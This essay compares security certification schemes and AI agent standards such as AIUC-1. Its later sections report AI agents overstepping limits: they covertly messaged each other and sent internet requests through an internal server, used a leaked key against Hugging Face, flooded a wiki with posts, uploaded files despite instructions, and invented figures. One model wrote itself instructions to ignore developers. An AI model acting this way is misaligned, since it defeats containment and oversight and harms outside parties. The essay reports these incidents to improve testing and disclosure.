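Governments wrote the Common Criteria, an international standard for testing the security of computer products, mainly to help them buy safer products themselves. Under the earlier American system, government staff did the testing at public expense, and makers complained that it was slow. Under the Common Criteria, the maker picks a licensed commercial laboratory and pays it. Ross Anderson, whose work on the lemons problem came up earlier, warned in 2001 that makers would shop around for the least demanding laboratory.

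The maker can also influence what the laboratory checks, because it writes the list of security claims for its product. In October 2002 Microsoft's Windows 2000 passed at a fairly demanding level, but against requirements that assumed a "non-hostile and well-managed user community". Ten months later the Blaster worm spread across the internet by infecting Windows 2000 and Windows XP. The certificate had been accurate, but few buyers would have wanted to know only how secure Windows was under that assumption.

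In 2008 Saar Drimer, Steven Murdoch and Anderson showed that they could tap card details and PINs from two widely used British card terminals, in one case with little more than a paper clip. The banks' trade body had described the terminals as evaluated under the Common Criteria, but the government office in charge of the British scheme had never certified them. The evaluation reports were secret. Customers could bear the loss, because a bank might refuse a refund if the thief had used the correct PIN.

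Chips for bank cards and passports generally get tougher tests, and the banks and governments that buy them have a lot to lose. Even so, in 2017 researchers at Masaryk University found that certified Infineon chips were producing weak encryption keys, and Estonia had to suspend the digital certificates on about 760,000 identity cards. The testers also had something to lose, since a few specialised laboratories depend on this work. They may simply have missed a difficult mathematical flaw.

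Procurement rules explain much of the demand for these certificates. From July 2002, American policy required national security systems to use evaluated products, so makers needed a certificate to sell into that market, even if buyers thought little of it. In 2006 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that the American scheme lacked measures of its effectiveness. The scheme later moved towards fixed tests for each type of product, which leaves makers less room to choose claims that are easy to meet.

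### Website trust seals

In the late 1990s, websites began displaying seals to reassure visitors about privacy. The two best-known American schemes, TRUSTe and BBBOnLine, wrote their own rules and charged the sites that applied. TRUSTe charged up to $7,999 a year and BBBOnLine up to $7,000. Neither accepted liability to the public, and TRUSTe's terms forbade visitors to rely on its certifications.

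Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, tested whether the seals showed that a site could be trusted. He used data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software visited websites automatically. The software entered a different e-mail address in each sign-up form and counted the junk mail that arrived. It also used virtual computers to install the programs it found and scan them for spyware. A single registration at one TRUSTe-certified site, which offered "free" gifts, led to 485 e-mails a week.

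| Group of sites | Sites checked | Untrustworthy sites | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe-certified | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Not TRUSTe-certified | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| BBBOnLine-certified | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |

A site with a TRUSTe seal was more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as a site without one. Complicated sites might both seek certification more often and fail more of SiteAdvisor's tests, so Edelman repeated the comparison using only sites with downloads or sign-up forms. The difference remained, as it did after he allowed for each site's popularity and type.

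TRUSTe's record worsened over time. None of its 28 members in January 1998 was untrustworthy by this measure, compared with 3.4% of 1,554 members in January 2006. (The 3.4% covers all members, whereas the 5.4% covers only popular sites.) Edelman thinks this happened because reputable early members gave the seal a good name, which worse sites could then use while the public was slow to notice. The trend is less certain than the main result because he judged earlier members by their recent behaviour.

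Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, and TRUSTe's rules did not prohibit everything that SiteAdvisor penalised. In a reply to an earlier version of the study, TRUSTe (2006) said that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every successful applicant had to change something first. The study and TRUSTe could both be right, because a site could rewrite its privacy policy to satisfy TRUSTe and keep sending junk mail.

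In a later, documented case of missed checks, the FTC (2015) alleged that TRUSTe had skipped promised annual recertifications more than 1,000 times between 2006 and 2013. TRUSTe put this at about one case in ten, according to The Register (2014). Under the settlement announced by the FTC (2014), it agreed to pay $200,000, or less than $200 for each skipped review. Consumer groups called the sum too low to deter anyone. MediaPost's *TRUSTe Finalizes Settlement With FTC* quotes the agency's reply that the sum reflected "a significant portion" of what clients had paid for the missing reviews. If so, TRUSTe may have kept some of that money after the settlement, though it also had legal costs and bad publicity.

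The profit motive alone doesn't explain TRUSTe's poor results, because TRUSTe was still a non-profit when Edelman collected his data in 2006. It became a for-profit company in 2008. The FTC may have helped the weak seals survive by endorsing private certification in 1999 as an alternative to broad privacy regulation.

BBBOnLine also charged its members, but its results look better. It required applicants to belong to a local Better Business Bureau and have a satisfactory record of handling complaints, whereas TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' own assessments. The evidence is weak, since 287 sites picked at random would include three or fewer bad ones about 7% of the time. The stricter checks also took longer. BBBOnLine reported only 631 certificates, had a backlog of applications, and eventually closed its privacy seal to new applicants.

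### Antivirus tests and MITRE

Antivirus laboratories write their own tests, in some cases following guidelines they agreed with vendors through the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO). Vendors often pay to take part or to display an award. Users lose money if a bad product does well in the tests, and vendors have a strong reason to design for the tests instead of real attacks. In 2015 three leading laboratories withdrew their awards from Qihoo 360, a Chinese antivirus company, after finding that the software it sent them did not use the same detection engine as the version most customers had.

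Public scores may also have improved some products. Microsoft's built-in antivirus software went from near the bottom of one laboratory's results in the early 2010s to top marks by the end of the decade. But Microsoft was building a large security business in those years, so it would have had good reason to improve the software anyway.

NSS Labs sold its research to companies that bought security products, though vendors could also pay to reuse its reports. Funding from buyers removed some of the usual conflicts of interest, but it didn't prevent mistakes or legal costs. In 2017 the security company CrowdStrike asked a court to stop NSS Labs from publishing a test of CrowdStrike's software, and the court refused. NSS Labs later sued CrowdStrike, two other vendors and AMTSO, accusing them of conspiring against independent tests. When it settled with CrowdStrike in 2019, it withdrew the disputed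 results and accepted that its test had been incomplete. The original company closed in 2020.

MITRE, the non-profit whose test method VectorCertain borrowed, runs a different kind of test called the ATT&CK Evaluations. Its staff imitate the techniques of known hackers and publish what each product detected, without naming a winner. Vendors take part voluntarily and pay a fee. The test is "open-book", meaning vendors know roughly what to prepare for.

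Techzine reports that the number of participants in MITRE's evaluations fell from 30 in 2022 to 29, then 19, and then 11 in 2025. The 2025 dropouts included Microsoft, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks. Infosecurity Magazine's *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Pull Out of MITRE Evaluations Test* (2025) calls Microsoft's decision particularly surprising because the company had used its ranking in its marketing.

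The vendors blamed the work involved. SentinelOne (2025) wanted to concentrate on its products, and Palo Alto Networks said it was moving engineering and testing staff to other priorities. This is plausible, but Palo Alto Networks also boasted in its statement of detecting 100% of the techniques in the previous two rounds, so it couldn't improve on its results and could easily do worse. Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return* mentions investment in other areas and changes in the market, and notes that the 2025 test had changed a great deal.

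Perfect scores were less informative than they sounded. Allie Mellen, a Forrester analyst quoted by SecurityWeek, warned that a vendor claiming 100% had probably shown only its favourable results, used unrealistic settings, or treated the exercise as a competition. Honest, detailed results still help buyers who read them closely, but buyers can't compare a product that wasn't tested. When several large vendors leave together, buyers also can't tell from their absence which of them expected to do badly.

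### SOC 2 reports

The AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, wrote the rules for SOC 2, the kind of audit that Modal cites for its sandboxes. A company picks and pays its own auditor, which must be an accounting firm. Business customers often ask for a SOC 2 report before they buy, so a company may need one mainly to close a sale. If the report is wrong and a breach follows, those customers may bear the losses.

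In March 2026 an anonymous group of customers accused Delve, a start-up that helps companies obtain SOC 2 reports, of faking much of the process. DeepDelver (2026), in *Delve*, alleges that the platform supplied ready-made evidence, including minutes of board meetings that never happened, and that Delve wrote auditors' conclusions for accounting firms to sign. Accounting rules require the auditor to be independent and to reach its own conclusions. The Tech (2026) reports that Delve's founders deny the allegations, calling them a "coordinated smear campaign", and that Delve has left the start-up programme Y Combinator.

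Cyber Matters, a blog, repeats the group's claim that 493 of 494 leaked reports were nearly identical, down to the same grammatical errors. Real audits share some standard wording, but the same mistakes in hundreds of reports would be hard to explain if the auditors had worked independently. The blog also emphasizes that all 259 reports covering a period of time listed no security incidents, which is weaker evidence. If each company had a 1% chance of an incident serious enough to report, there would be about a 7% chance that none of the 259 had one. If each had a 2% chance, that would fall to about 0.5%.

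If DeepDelver's account is accurate, Delve first asked for $15,000, then came down to $6,000 and added a second certification and a 200-hour security test when the customer mentioned a competitor. Even if the whole $6,000 went to the test, that is $30 an hour. At the $100 an hour used earlier for a developer's time, the test alone would cost $20,000. A buyer that mainly wants the certificate has little reason to complain about an easy audit. By the same account, the customer noticed warning signs but wanted to finish quickly, and knowingly adopted inaccurate security policies.

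The customer may still be harmed, as IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that liability for flawed certifications may fall on the companies that relied on them. Price competition is not limited to one start-up. KPMG complains that new firms offer these reports at steep discounts, though as an established auditor it has a financial interest in higher prices.

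Software that automates paperwork may explain part of the fall in prices without any loss of quality. The accountants' own checks are too infrequent to show quickly whether quality has fallen. According to the AICPA's *Peer Review Summary* (2025), another firm reviews each auditing practice once every three years, so an auditor that signs 300 reports a year could sign 900 between reviews. The Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* describes new guidance for those reviewers, and CertPro, which sells compliance services, says the AICPA planned closer oversight from June 2026. Good public evidence is lacking on whether companies with SOC 2 reports have fewer breaches than similar companies without them.

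### Does exposure to loss predict quality?

| Standard | Who wrote it | Who paid the tester | Who lost if the test was wrong | What happened to safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UL | UL, with insurers' experts | Insurers at first, later manufacturers | Fire insurers, owners and users | Fires fell, but for several reasons; asbestos spread |
| PCI DSS | Card networks | Merchants | Banks, and merchants through fines | Breaches at companies that had passed; chips cut counterfeit fraud |
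| Common Criteria | Governments | Product makers | Buyers and users | Overall effect unmeasured; some serious misses |
| TRUSTe | TRUSTe | Websites | Visitors | Certified sites were worse than others |
| BBBOnLine | BBBOnLine | Websites | Visitors | Certified sites looked better, on thin evidence |
| Antivirus tests | Laboratories, some with vendors | Mostly vendors | Users | Some products improved; some vendors gamed the tests |
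| MITRE | MITRE | Vendors | Buyers | Effect on breaches unknown; large vendors left |
| SOC 2 | Accountants' body | Audited companies | Their customers, and sometimes the companies | Effect on breaches unknown |

The payer's exposure to loss is a poor predictor on this evidence, partly because it varies so little. In most cases the company under test paid, and somebody else bore most of the loss. The exceptions were NSS Labs and UL in its early years, which got much of their money from people who would lose if a bad product passed. UL's results seem to have been good, but NSS Labs withdrew the results of a disputed test, so these two cases don't establish a rule. UL also kept its reputation after manufacturers took over the funding.

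The cases fit better with a slightly different explanation, that a certificate keeps its value when the people who bear the loss can judge it and refuse it. Fire insurers could ignore a label they didn't trust. In theory website visitors could too, but they couldn't see which sites sold their addresses. A new certification scheme for AI agents has ties to insurance, as early UL did. Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, reports that the accountants' body has joined with AIUC to certify agents, and AIUC also sells insurance for them.

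Market power could explain the same pattern. The fire insurers and the card networks both stood to lose money, or acted for companies that did, and both could impose terms on nearly everyone they dealt with. A group of small deployers would also stand to lose money but would lack that power. These cases are also famous, so they are a poor sample of security standards in general.

PCI DSS fits the theory badly. Merchants paid the assessors and could face large fines after a breach, yet companies that had passed still suffered some of the biggest breaches on record. Merchants may have thought a fine was unlikely when they chose an assessor. BBBOnLine is an exception in the other direction. It apparently chose its members well, even though it charged them fees and accepted no liability. It was probably careful because the older Better Business Bureau network had a reputation to protect. The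 seal didn't survive because too few websites wanted to go through the checks.

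## Who is writing the standards for agents?

A strict standard for agents could fail for the same reason BBBOnLine's seal did if vendors can choose an easier one. Vendors already have several standards to choose from. The main one designed specifically to certify agents is AIUC-1, from the insurance start-up AIUC.

| Standard | Status | Author and main funding | Who checks, and who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
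| AIUC-1 | In use, with an update every quarter | AIUC, a company backed by investors, with outside contributors | AIUC tests and an accredited firm audits; the applicant pays |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | In use since December 2023 | Committees of national standards bodies, funded by membership fees and sales | A certification company; the applicant pays |
| STAR for AI | In use since October 2025 | Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit funded largely by companies | The applicant itself at the first level, with an outside certificate at the second; the applicant pays |
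| OWASP's top ten risks for agents | First list published in December 2025 | Volunteers at OWASP, a non-profit funded by members and sponsors | Nobody |
| NIST's work on agents | Initiative launched in February 2026 | The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, funded by taxpayers | Nobody, unless a customer or agency asks for an assessment |
| European standards for the AI Act | Originally due in April 2025, but late | CEN and CENELEC, funded by their members and the European Commission | Usually the maker itself; sometimes an outside body that the maker pays |

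(The ISO in the table is the International Organization for Standardization, not the insurance body with the same initials.)

Some of these bodies work together. *Lovable gets AI agent certification backed by Lloyd's insurance* (Stan, 2026) lists the Cloud Security Alliance, Stanford, MIT and MITRE among the contributors to AIUC-1. In *What is AIUC-1?*, Sigman (2026) recommends combining AIUC-1 with ISO/IEC 42001, because the first covers a particular agent and the second covers how a company manages AI in general. The division is sensible, though Sigman works for Schellman, an audit firm that gains when a customer buys both.

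### A written policy or a test result?

A company's settings can appear to isolate its agents and still fail to contain them. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company had disabled internet access and communication between agents in many of its training environments. But it let agents install software through Artifactory, an internal server with limited internet access. The agents left each other messages on this server and made it send internet requests for them. An auditor who read only the settings would have concluded that the agents were isolated. To find the leak, the auditor would have had to try to get out of the environment or look closely at what the agents were doing.

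AIUC-1 requires both kinds of evidence. Published counts of its requirements range from 49, in the January 2026 version that LatticeFlow's *AIUC-1 / AI Agent Standard* covers, to the 51 that Stan reported in August. They include sandboxed execution. AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, written for the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, shows how some of them would apply to an agent that might issue an unauthorised refund:

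- For permissions, the deployer shows the settings that restrict the agent to approved tools, along with any limits on the rate or size of transactions.
- For logging, it produces records of the agent's tool calls.
- For testing, an assessor "attempts unauthorized actions, restricted-data access, and decisions outside the intended scope".

Human approval of sensitive actions is a supplemental control, which a deployer may leave out. An unofficial summary by Open Cybersecurity lists controls that let users pause, stop or redirect an agent. AIUC advised the Financial Stability Board that institutions should test whether their staff can stop an agent, which is better evidence than a screenshot of a stop button.

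ISO/IEC 42001 requires much less testing of this kind. For example, a company must decide at which stages to log events, and must log them at least while the AI system is in use. An auditor checks that the company has a procedure and follows it, but nobody has to attack the agent. The first level of the Cloud Security Alliance's scheme is a self-assessment questionnaire. The second level adds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, so it has much the same weakness.

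OWASP (the Open Worldwide Application Security Project) publishes a free list of security risks for agents. It includes misuse of tools, abuse of access rights and unexpected code execution, for which OWASP recommends sandboxes. The list is a useful checklist, but a vendor can claim to follow it without passing an audit.

NIST is adapting its general catalogue of security controls to AI, including single agents and groups of agents. The catalogue already applies the principle of least privilege to programs, so a program acting for a user should have only the access its task needs. NIST's assessment guide lets assessors check this by reading documents, interviewing staff or testing the system. A cheap assessment will probably rely on documents and interviews rather than testing.

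The EU's AI Act requires "high-risk" systems to keep automatic logs and to let a person halt them with a stop button or something similar. The European standards are meant to detail how makers can comply. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, partly because the standards weren't ready. Most agents would fall outside these rules anyway, since the high-risk category covers uses such as hiring and credit scoring, not ordinary programming or booking gym classes.

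Even a demanding test can miss rare failures. *AIUC-1*, an anonymous web guide and a weak source, reports that the certification of UiPath, an automation software company, covered more than 2,000 risk scenarios. Anthropic reviewed its own records and found about one serious incident per 47,000 test runs. 2,000 runs would have about a 4% chance of revealing a fault that rare. A good tester can improve those odds by choosing situations where an agent is likely to misbehave, so the choice of scenarios matters more than their number.

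### One company with several jobs

AIUC publishes AIUC-1 and also helps assess agents against it. As Sigman describes the process, AIUC's staff first look for gaps in the applicant's controls and help close them. They then test the agent with simulated attacks. Finally, an audit firm examines the evidence and decides whether the agent meets the standard. The process usually takes four to eight weeks.

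The number of audit firms is growing. Schellman was the first, according to Aguardic's *AIUC-1 Has 51 Requirements. Here's Which Ones You Can Actually Automate* (2026), and Sensiba (2026), an accounting firm, announced its accreditation in November. Bramwell reports that AIUC and the AICPA are promoting their joint certification as the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risks of AI agents. The joint certification could make AIUC-1 familiar to every company that already buys SOC 2 reports.

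The best argument for AIUC's model is that a certifier with a stake in the insurance can lose money when it certifies a bad agent. Stan makes the same argument for AIUC-1: "Someone has to be willing to lose money if the controls fail." TRUSTe, by contrast, accepted no liability to the people who relied on its seal. An insurer also sees claims, which can show it where its tests are too easy. AIUC updates the standard each quarter, so it can fix such problems fairly quickly.

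Frequent testing also suits agents better than a yearly certificate alone. Resilient Cyber, a newsletter whose author belongs to the AIUC-1 consortium, describes annual certification with outside tests every quarter. If the length of tasks that agents can complete doubles every four months, as Trout and colleagues report, it grows by about two-thirds between quarterly tests. AIUC told the Financial Stability Board that a change to an agent's model, tools or permissions should also lead to a new assessment of whatever the change affects.

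AIUC's incentive to be careful depends on how much of a loss it would bear. Stan writes that customers who use a certified agent are insured through Lloyd's of London. But Drata, which sells compliance software, writes in *New Framework Support* (2026) that insurance "can be paired" with the standard, so some certificates may come without it. Even when there is a policy, insurers at Lloyd's may pay most of a claim.

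Suppose AIUC could earn $40,000 in fees by certifying a weak agent that has a 5% chance of causing a $2 million insured loss. The expected claim is $100,000. Ignoring premiums, AIUC would lose money on average if it had to pay the whole claim. If it paid only 10%, its expected cost would be $10,000 and its expected profit $30,000. Refusing the certificate would make financial sense only if AIUC had to pay more than 40% of the claim. If the customer bought no insurance, AIUC would risk only its reputation.

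The insurers at Lloyd's would then have a reason to check AIUC's work, and could stop backing its policies if claims were too high. They might judge it better than AIUC's customers can. But there have been few claims so far, so the insurers could take years to notice if the tests were too lenient.

AIUC also has reasons to be lenient. Each certificate can bring in fees and perhaps an insurance customer. Investors have put $40 million into the company and presumably expect it to grow (Neely, 2026, *AIUC $40m*). AIUC's staff also help applicants prepare for the tests that AIUC runs. The final audit provides some protection, but the auditor has to rely partly on AIUC's test results.

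The outside contributors don't remove this conflict. According to the anonymous guide, the voice-AI company ElevenLabs was both a technical contributor to the standard and an early recipient of its certificate. Companies that build agents know a lot about how agents fail, so excluding them would be foolish, but they also benefit from requirements their own products can meet. arc42's *AIUC-1*, a page on a site about software quality, warns that a single small company drives the initiative.

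AIUC could also gain by keeping rivals out. Trout and colleagues suggest that reinsurers encourage insurers to treat certain standards as a sign of lower risk, and possibly as a minimum requirement for cover. They also want governments to recognise effective private standards in their purchasing rules. Both ideas are reasonable, and both would help AIUC if AIUC-1 became the recognised standard. Rival insurers would then have to send their customers to AIUC for testing, and AIUC would learn where those customers' agents were weak.

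There is little sign of this so far. The recommendations by Trout and colleagues are about standards in general, and AIUC told the Financial Stability Board that its proposals "need not prescribe a particular certification framework". Insurers could guard against the problem by accepting equivalent tests from other organisations and by insisting that whoever tests an agent did not help prepare it.

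### Outsiders and developers' own tests

Most of these standards protect third parties only indirectly. Sigman describes AIUC-1's reliability requirements as a way to prevent harm to customers, but separate requirements cover misuse that could harm society, such as cyber-attacks. Limits on an agent's tools also protect outsiders, whatever their main purpose. For example, a booking agent that can change only its own user's bookings can't take a stranger off the waiting list.

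ISO/IEC 42001 covers outsiders more directly, since it requires a company to assess how its AI systems could affect individuals and society. But a company can complete that assessment without testing anything. The AI Act goes further because it is meant to protect people's health, safety and fundamental rights, including those of people who never chose to use the system. It would do less for a company like Hugging Face, whose losses were mainly financial.

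The standards leave an even larger gap in developers' internal testing, where the Hugging Face breach began. AIUC-1 certifies particular deployments, and AIUC rightly argues that testing only the underlying model can't show whether a company has set up its agent safely. But the research model behind most of the breach had no deployment to certify. Developers choose what their ISO/IEC 42001 certificates cover, so they can include their research or leave it out. The AI Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a product reaches the market, except for testing in real-world conditions.

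OWASP's and NIST's advice can also apply to test environments, and NIST has proposed controls specifically for AI developers. Following either organization's advice is voluntary. None of the standards in the table would have required OpenAI to show an outsider that its July tests were contained.

A standard for internal tests would need some requirements that a standard for customers' agents might leave out. Before the breach, 198 of the 898 tasks in the ExploitGym test remained unsolved by any OpenAI model. These unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on their message board during the breach. OpenAI concluded that agents tried riskier strategies when they were stuck and rarely gave up. A standard could therefore require developers to give agents an acceptable way to abandon a task and to limit how long agents can keep trying. Both rules would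 take little effort to adopt, though neither would replace isolation.

Developers and standard-setters would also have to agree on what to record. AIUC wants auditors to rely on records of an agent's actions, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect what it did. That is a good rule for deciding what happened after an accident, but the reasoning can be very useful as an early warning. During the breach, one agent wrote that it was attacking Hugging Face with a leaked key and that this was "potentially outside intended scope". Under a standard that required only action logs, monitors would lose some of the clearest warnings they could get. AIUC would allow companies to keep summaries of the reasoning as a supplement.

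### What OpenAI now discloses

Disclosure can reveal the internal failures that certification misses. OpenAI introduced its reporting framework after outside researchers revealed an incident the company had not made public. In September 2026, a group led by the Nightingale Collective reported that OpenAI's agents had written to DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that the researchers found roughly 17,000 posts on the site, which had received about 20 edits in the previous decade.

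OpenAI admitted that it had not disclosed the episode. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* adds, citing Reuters, that the company's leaders had known about it for weeks. OpenAI had signed an EU code of practice with deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but thousands of posts on a dormant wiki didn't clearly count as either.

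The framework followed on 16 September. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, explain that any employee can flag a suspected case for the safety and alignment teams to review. The teams then assign it to one of three tracks:

| Track | When OpenAI says it will publish |
|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | Within six business days |
| Minor investigation | Within 12 business days |
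| Larger investigation | Later, possibly with an initial notice before the investigation ends |

An employee who wants a case disclosed but is overruled can appeal to senior leaders. Security concerns, legal duties and agreements about when to reveal software flaws can delay publication.

OpenAI published six cases with the framework. In one, a model searched GitHub for leaked access keys and invented earnings figures when it couldn't get the real ones. In another, agents that had been told to use only local files uploaded a workbook to public websites so that other agents could fetch it. OpenAI also found 27 working summaries in which an unreleased model had written itself instructions to ignore messages from developers.

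The public could not have learned about these cases from a certificate. A certificate shows that an agent passed certain tests on certain dates, and some of the models in these cases were still in training. Testers also can't check for a failure nobody has thought of. Once a developer describes agents leaving messages on a software server, other companies can look for the same behaviour on their own servers, and AIUC or NIST can write a requirement to address it.

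But disclosure depends on the developer noticing the problem, which can take a long time. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* describes the six cases as behaviour the company had observed in the previous six months, while Fried and Sabin date the earliest to the previous October. If both are right, OpenAI took about five to eleven months to notice that case.

The framework is voluntary, and OpenAI decides which cases belong on which track. Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that he hoped it would inform regulation as well as shared standards. A regulator that adopts it should change the deadlines. Complex cases involving third parties generally go on the slowest track, so the public may wait longest to hear about the failures that hurt outsiders. Those cases take time to investigate properly, but a company can warn the people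 affected before it finishes investigating.
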